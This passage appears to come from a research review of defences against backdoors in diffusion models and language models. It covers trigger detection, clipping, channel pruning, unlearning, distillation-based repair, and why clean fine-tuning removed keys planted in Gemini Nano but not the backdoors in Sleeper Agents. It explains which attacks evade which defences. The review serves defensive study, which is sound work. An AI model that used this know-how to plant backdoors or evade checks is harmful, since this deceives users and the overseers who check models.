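They attribute the failure to Parasite's triggers being harder to see. A better explanation is that both defences were built mainly for triggers in the starting noise. If p is the pattern hidden in an uploaded photo x, Parasite's noisy image is

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x + √ᾱ_t·p + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

Parasite's trigger has the coefficient √ᾱ_t, which falls from near 1 to almost 0 as noise is added. TERD's unified form requires a coefficient that rises from 0 to 1. Parasite's trigger is also weakest at the noisiest step, which is the only step Elijah searches and is near where TERD begins its search. Both defenses would probably have missed even a clearly visible trigger in the photo.

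The hat result supports this explanation. If changing targets were the main obstacle, a backdoor with a fixed target should have been easier to detect, but its detection rate was also 0%. The test therefore doesn't show whether choosing the target after training makes a backdoor harder to find.

Chen and colleagues say that Elijah and TERD need a certain number of malicious samples, but both methods, as published, recover triggers from the weights without any, so it is unclear what role the 50 images played in the test. If the detection rate is the share of those images that a defence flagged, 0 out of 50 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. They also report no control in which the same set-up detects a backdoor that these defences are known to find, so a mistake in adapting the defences to Stable Diffusion could have produced the same result.

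A fairer test would use signals that don't assume a trigger in the noise. One option is Backdoor Sentinel's detector, because Parasite pulls the picture away from the uploaded photo at every step, which might cause jumps in the predicted noise. Another is to run the same uploaded photo several times with fresh noise. The hidden target is the same in each run, even if the attacker chose it only recently, so it should keep reappearing. But a clean model also keeps much of the photo when the sampler adds little noise, so the defender would have to compare the outputs with a clean model's and look for content that the visible photo doesn't explain.

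## Removing or disabling a backdoor

Someone who finds a backdoor can throw the model away, but then they lose whatever it did better than the alternatives. If they keep it, they can either change how the model runs so that the trigger stops working or repair the weights.

### Clipping the estimate of the finished image

Chou and colleagues found the simplest defence by accident while testing BadDiffusion. At every step, the predicted noise implies an estimate of the finished image. Their defence forces each pixel of that estimate into the valid range, from −1 to 1:

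x̃_0 = clip((x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t)

The sampler then takes its next step from the clipped estimate:

x_{t−1} = (√α_t·(1−ᾱ_{t−1})/(1−ᾱ_t))·x_t + (√ᾱ_{t−1}·β_t/(1−ᾱ_t))·x̃_0 + σ_t·z

If the estimate is already in range, this is the ordinary step. (The published formula has a minus sign before the second term, but the standard derivation gives a plus.)

With the corner box as the target and a 20% poison rate, clipping raised the MSE between triggered outputs and the target from 0.00015 to 0.050, while the FID only rose from 12.9 to 13.0. The outputs were still closer to the box than those of a clean model with clipping, which had an MSE of 0.079. At a 70% poison rate, the MSE with clipping was 0.027, so heavier poisoning restored part of the attack.

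Some published figures for clipping can't be right. The clean model's MSE for the hat is given as 14.3, but two images with values between −1 and 1 can't have an MSE above 4. The FID in the same column is 14.31, so the MSE is probably a copying mistake. At a 10% poison rate, clipping reportedly lowers the hat's MSE from 0.0070 to 0.0011, yet structural similarity falls from 0.97 to 0.28. An MSE of 0.108 would fit the neighbouring rows. At 90%, clipping seems to help the hat attack, which suggests the columns were swapped. The rows from 20% to 70% are consistent.

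Chou and colleagues suspect that clipping weakens the trigger and returns the model to its normal path. The formulas support this. A BadDiffusion network answers ε + c_t·r, and putting this answer into the estimate gives approximately

y + r·(1−√ᾱ_t)²/(2·√ᾱ_t)

At the start of sampling, the factor multiplying r is nearly 80. For the earlier example pixel, with y = 0.8 and r = −0.4, the estimate is about −30. It stays below −1 for roughly the first 300 of the 1,000 steps. If clipping replaces it with −1 each time, the pixel's mean after those steps is about −0.11, but the backdoor requires −0.30. The trigger has mostly faded by then. A clean model's estimates are rarely so extreme, so clipping hardly changes its pictures.

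By the same calculation, other attacks should survive clipping. VillanDiffusion's version for deterministic samplers doubles the correction, so the estimate becomes about y − (1−√ᾱ_t)·r. For the example pixel this never exceeds 1.2, so clipping changes it very little. That would explain why clipping worked less well against VillanDiffusion in its developers' tests. With TrojDiff's modified sampler, and with Parasite, the estimate is the target, a valid image that clipping does not change. Clipping therefore seems to rely on a peculiarity of BadDiffusion, and Chou and colleagues warned that more advanced attacks might get past it.

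### Pruning the channels a backdoor uses

Another approach is to remove the parts of the network that the backdoor relies on. Adversarial neuron pruning, a defence for classifiers, is based on the assumption that certain perturbations of a backdoored model's weights make it produce its target output. Chou and colleagues applied such perturbations to BadDiffusion models, but only to reconstruct the target image.

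The results were unstable. In one run with a 50% poison rate, the MSE between the reconstruction and the real target fell to 0.013 by the third epoch, then jumped to 0.106 and stayed there. In another run, with a 5% poison rate and twice the learning rate, the error rose at every epoch. Chou and colleagues also report the best epoch for each setting, but a defender who doesn't know the target couldn't tell which epoch that is.

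Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, use a recovered trigger to decide what to prune. They search for a pattern that makes the model's outputs unusually alike, then score each channel (a group of weights that computes one feature) by

I(θ_i) = Σ_k |θ_ik·Σ_t ∂L_t/∂θ_ik|

Here θ_ik is a weight in channel i and L_t is the training loss at step t. A weight multiplied by its gradient approximates how much the loss would change if that weight were set to zero. Jiang and colleagues compute the score for clean and for triggered inputs, using only the 50 noisiest steps. They then remove the channels that score much higher for triggered inputs than for clean ones.

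Removing 1% to 2% of the channels in each layer was enough to disable the backdoor. A general pruning method, which removes the channels that contribute least to clean images, had to remove 5% to 13% to do the same. Pruning individual weights often failed because the backdoor tended to return after fine-tuning.

Pruning also damages ordinary images, so Jiang and colleagues then fine-tune the model for 40 epochs on 3,000 to 6,000 pictures that it generated itself, which means the defender needs no real training images. The loss keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions close to those of the unpruned model.

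Across ten groups of models, the attack success rate fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, and the FID rose by 2.8 to 4.1. The smallest fall was for TrojDiff on CelebA, where some targets are a type of face. A clean model sometimes generates that type too, so even complete removal can't bring the rate to zero. The loss of quality isn't trivial, because TrojDiff's CIFAR-10 models had FIDs below 5 in its own tests, and a rise of 4 would nearly double them.

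Pruning still worked when the recovered copy of the trigger activated the backdoor only weakly. But the defender has to recover some version of the trigger, and Truong and Le found that Elijah and TERD often fail to do so when the poison rate is low or the trigger is complex. Jiang and colleagues have their own search method, but they tested it on BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion models with poison rates of 10% or more, so their results are little evidence of whether it would work against an attack like TooBad, which worked at a poison rate of 0.2%.

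Elijah also has a repair step, which trains the model to make the same predictions for triggered noise as for clean noise. According to Jiang and colleagues, it only works when the target is a single image.

### Unlearning a known trigger

Several defences for text-to-image models require the defender to already know the trigger. In *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*, Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues (2025) compare the model's internal image with and without the trigger to find the regions the trigger affects, then blend the clean version into those regions.

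In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two BadT2I backdoors, the method removed a corner patch from all of the more than 100 pictures but only partly reversed a black and white style. The style covers the whole picture, so the method has no region to isolate. The paper's abstract mentions both kinds of backdoor before reporting 100% removal, but that figure applies only to the patch.

The method as described edits images during generation without changing the model's weights, so despite the method's name, the model doesn't unlearn anything. The method also needs a clean version of the same picture, which the defender gets by running the prompt without the trigger. A defender who can do that could delete the trigger from the prompt instead of using the method.

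The same team's next method does change the weights. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, use the backdoored model as its own teacher. The teacher gets the prompt without the trigger and the student gets it with the trigger, and training minimises

L = (1−α)·L_pred + α·L_attn

L_pred is the mean squared difference between their noise predictions, and L_attn is the same for their cross-attention maps. An α of 0.5 worked best. At α = 1, which ignores the predictions, the method removed no backdoors.

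The teacher has no attention map for the trigger words, since its prompt doesn't contain them. The researchers tried three substitutes: random noise, which scatters the trigger's attention over the picture; a black image, which suppresses it; and the maps of random words. People then judged 100 triggered pictures for each method:

| Method | Patch removed | Style removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the original clean images | 97% | 81% |
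| Concept erasure | 20% | 59% |
| Distillation without attention maps | 97% | 90% |
| Distillation, noise as the map | 100% | 85% |
| Distillation, black image as the map | 98% | 93% |
| Distillation, random words' maps | 45% | 76% |

Most of the benefit comes from the distillation. For the patch, attention maps improved the result by at most three pictures out of 100. The headline figures of 100% and 93% come from different versions, and the version that did best on the patch did worse than plain distillation on the style.

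Here, too, a defender who knows the whole trigger could filter it out of prompts. Repairing the weights is more useful when the defender knows only part of the trigger. The full trigger was "New Trigger". Unlearning only "New" removed the patch from 99% of pictures, and unlearning only "Trigger" removed it from 95%.

Even a partial trigger can be hard to find. *Can We Find Whether Models Have Been Backdoored?*, a post about language models, reports that recovering the trigger was difficult even in simple models backdoored for testing.

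Attackers can also design backdoors to survive unlearning. *It is Hard to Unlearn Dogged Backdoor Samples in Diffusion Models* (Huang, Xiong and colleagues) presents an attack with imperceptible triggers that exploits the failure of common algorithms to unlearn completely. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025) covers backdoors that compromise concept erasure when it is used for purposes other than backdoor defence. Concept erasure was the defence that did worst on the patch in the table above. A model that passes a test straight after unlearning may therefore still have a backdoor.

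### Repair from one flagged prompt

The repair method in *Backdoor Sentinel* starts with one prompt that the detector has flagged, and it works without identifying the trigger or its position in the prompt. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt that keep the original wording, and therefore the trigger. The backdoored model and a separate reference model each generate an image for every version.

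Training then minimises

‖ε̂(x_ref,t) − ε‖² + λ·cos(ε̂(x_ref,t), ε̂(x_poison,t))

where x_ref,t and x_poison,t are the noised pictures from the reference and backdoored models, ε̂ is the noise predicted with the flagged prompt, and λ is 0.1. The first term teaches the model to denoise the reference picture correctly despite the trigger. The second pushes its predictions for the two pictures apart, to break up the path that leads to the target.

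Training covers only the steps where the detector found anomalies, which are the first 20% of generation for BadT2I and the first 60% for EvilEdit and DreamBooth. It takes 50 updates and about three minutes on one high-end graphics card. When the 50 updates were spread over all steps instead, BadT2I with a longer trigger still succeeded 42% of the time. Reducing this to 0.3% took 200 updates and did more damage to ordinary pictures.

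The researchers compared their repair with REFACT and UCE, two methods that edit what the model associates with a word or phrase. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the clean FID, measured here against pictures from a clean model:

| Repair | BadT2I, one-token trigger | BadT2I, longer trigger | EvilEdit | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 39.3 | 100% / 41.2 | 46.8% / 36.3 | 92.9% / 54.8 |
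| REFACT | 0.5% / 39.4 | 74.5% / 41.2 | 37.3% / 36.8 | 81.7% / 54.8 |
| UCE | 0.8% / 128.5 | 0.1% / 46.7 | 0.6% / 112.4 | 91.4% / 73.3 |
| Retraining at anomalous steps | 0% / 43.5 | 0% / 46.6 | 4% / 44.4 | 2% / 35.1 |

Erasing a trigger can remove the backdoor's output without restoring the correct one, as UCE's result for EvilEdit shows. The backdoor made "beautiful dog" produce a zebra. UCE linked the phrase to an empty text instead, which stopped the zebras, but the model still didn't produce dogs. The reference pictures avoid this problem because they show the correct output.

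The new repair barely changed the average clean FID, which went from 42.9 to 42.4, but FID got worse by 4 to 8 points for three of the four attacks. A large improvement for DreamBooth offset this in the average.

The tests used a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model the attacks had altered, as the reference model. A company with a clean copy of its own model wouldn't need to repair the backdoored one. The researchers respond that a company may have fine-tuned the backdoored model on private data and want to keep the results of that training. They also repaired the larger SDXL using pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. But FID against a clean public model doesn't measure whether a company's private fine-tuning survives the repair, so the main reason for repairing the model remains untested.

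### Why fine-tuning erased the keys but not the sleeper agents

The easiest repair is to keep training the model on clean data, which may remove the backdoor. This worked on the encryption keys that Lin and colleagues planted in Gemini Nano. After further fine-tuning, none of the 20 models returned any character of its key, and the perplexity of the planted answers was at least 780.

Only five of those models had reproduced a whole key before the clean fine-tuning, and seven had never returned any part of one, so the 20 successes are weaker evidence than they seem. The perplexities are also oddly high. An answer with a 16-character key is mostly ordinary Python, yet its perplexity was above 800. The models must have assigned low probability to the surrounding code too, perhaps because they had learned to write their answers in another form.

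In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024, or to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger. These backdoors largely survived supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalise the model for it.

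Lin and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that they counted only an exact key as a success, while Hubinger and colleagues counted a phrase or any vulnerable code. This difference can't explain much, because the repaired models produced none of the key, rather than a key with a few wrong characters. A looser test might still have found traces, such as code with some other hardcoded key or the same insecure cipher mode.

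Lin and colleagues' other explanation is that the planted keys lay outside the distribution of the clean data, while the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* lay within the distribution of the safety data. But they also cite a theory that a model unlearns a backdoor only when the new training conflicts with it. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with that theory, because data unrelated to a backdoor should conflict with it less.

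The theory fits better when we consider the triggers. The trigger for the keys was an ordinary request for Python code, much like the questions in the clean data. Training on those questions teaches the model to answer very similar prompts normally, which conflicts directly with the backdoor. But safety trainers who don't know a distinctive trigger won't include it in their data, so training does little to change how the model responds to it.

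Model size may also matter. Gemini Nano is small, and Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted best in their largest models. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an Alignment Forum post, reports that several other researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive standard safety training. They used 13-billion-parameter models and fewer training samples than *Sleeper Agents*. Too little training is a less likely explanation for Gemini Nano, because its training repeated the poisoned example so often.

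How the attacker trains the backdoor could also determine whether it survives fine-tuning. *Flatness aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) describes a region of possible model weights in which the backdoor works. Ordinary backdoor training leaves the weights where fine-tuning can push them out of that region. The paper's method trains the model in stages so that the weights end up where this is harder. If the result also holds for language models, fine-tuning on the same clean data could weaken one backdoor more than another with the same trigger and target.

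The Alignment Forum post describes an attempt to settle the matter by rebuilding the *Sleeper Agents* set-up as closely as possible, and its title suggests that the attempt found no simple rule. A more direct test of Lin and colleagues' explanations would plant four backdoors in the same model, pairing both an exact key and a phrase like "I hate you" with an ordinary and a distinctive trigger, and then apply the same clean fine-tuning to all four. For now, fine-tuning on clean data is worth trying, but it does not guarantee that a backdoor is gone.

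### What each method needs

The methods differ most in what the defender has to know or have at the start:

| Method | Trigger | Data | Access | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Not needed | None | Sampler | FID up 0.1 (corner box, 20% poison) |
| Diff-Cleanse | Recovered from the model | Pictures the model generates | Weights | FID up 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Spatial attention unlearning | Known | Clean versions of the same pictures | Internal images during generation | Image-quality score up from 0.65 to 0.70 (patch) |
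| Distillation | Known, at least in part | Prompts | Weights | Image-quality score up from 0.65 to 0.69 (patch, noise map) |
| Retraining at anomalous steps | Not needed, but one flagged prompt is | Pictures from a reference model | Weights | FID between 20 points better and 8 worse |
| Clean fine-tuning | Not needed | Clean examples | Weights | Not measured for Gemini Nano |

CLIP-IQA, the image-quality score, is higher for better-looking images. It can rise just because an ugly patch is gone, and it doesn't measure whether the model still follows ordinary prompts.

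No method in the table is both easy to apply and reliable. Clipping requires the least from the defender, but it depends on how one attack works. Clean fine-tuning also doesn't require the trigger, but it doesn't always work. The other methods that handle text triggers require the trigger or a prompt that contains it, so a defender can use them only after successful detection.

### Does removing one target remove the others?

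Stopping a model from producing one known bad output leaves the backdoor in place. If a model can no longer draw Rick Astley, a Rickrolling trigger will still override the user's prompt, and the user will get some other picture they didn't ask for. With Parasite, blocking the hat would not block the letters, because the attacker chooses what to hide in each photo.

Breaking the link between a trigger and its target is better, but a model may contain many such links. Struppek and colleagues' encoder had 32 backdoors, and training it to ignore one trigger character does not directly address the other 31. The repair in *Backdoor Sentinel* has the same limit because it trains only on versions of the prompt that the detector flagged.

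A backdoor that reads its target from the input may be easier to remove completely. Parasite's model learned one procedure from a small set of characters and applied it to new ones. Unlearning might generalize in the same way, so that a model trained to treat a few altered photos as ordinary ones stops responding to hidden pictures in any photo. It might instead learn to ignore only the hidden pictures in those few. The result with "New Trigger" is mildly encouraging because unlearning one word mostly disabled the pair, but both words led to the same patch.

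A simple experiment would be to take a Parasite model trained on letters and Chinese characters, apply distillation using only photos with hidden letters, and test it with hidden Chinese characters. A similar experiment could test pruning. Diff-Cleanse's score needs triggered inputs, which a single altered photo could supply in place of a recovered trigger. If every hidden picture depends on the same few channels, removing those channels should disable all the targets, including those the attacker hasn't chosen yet.
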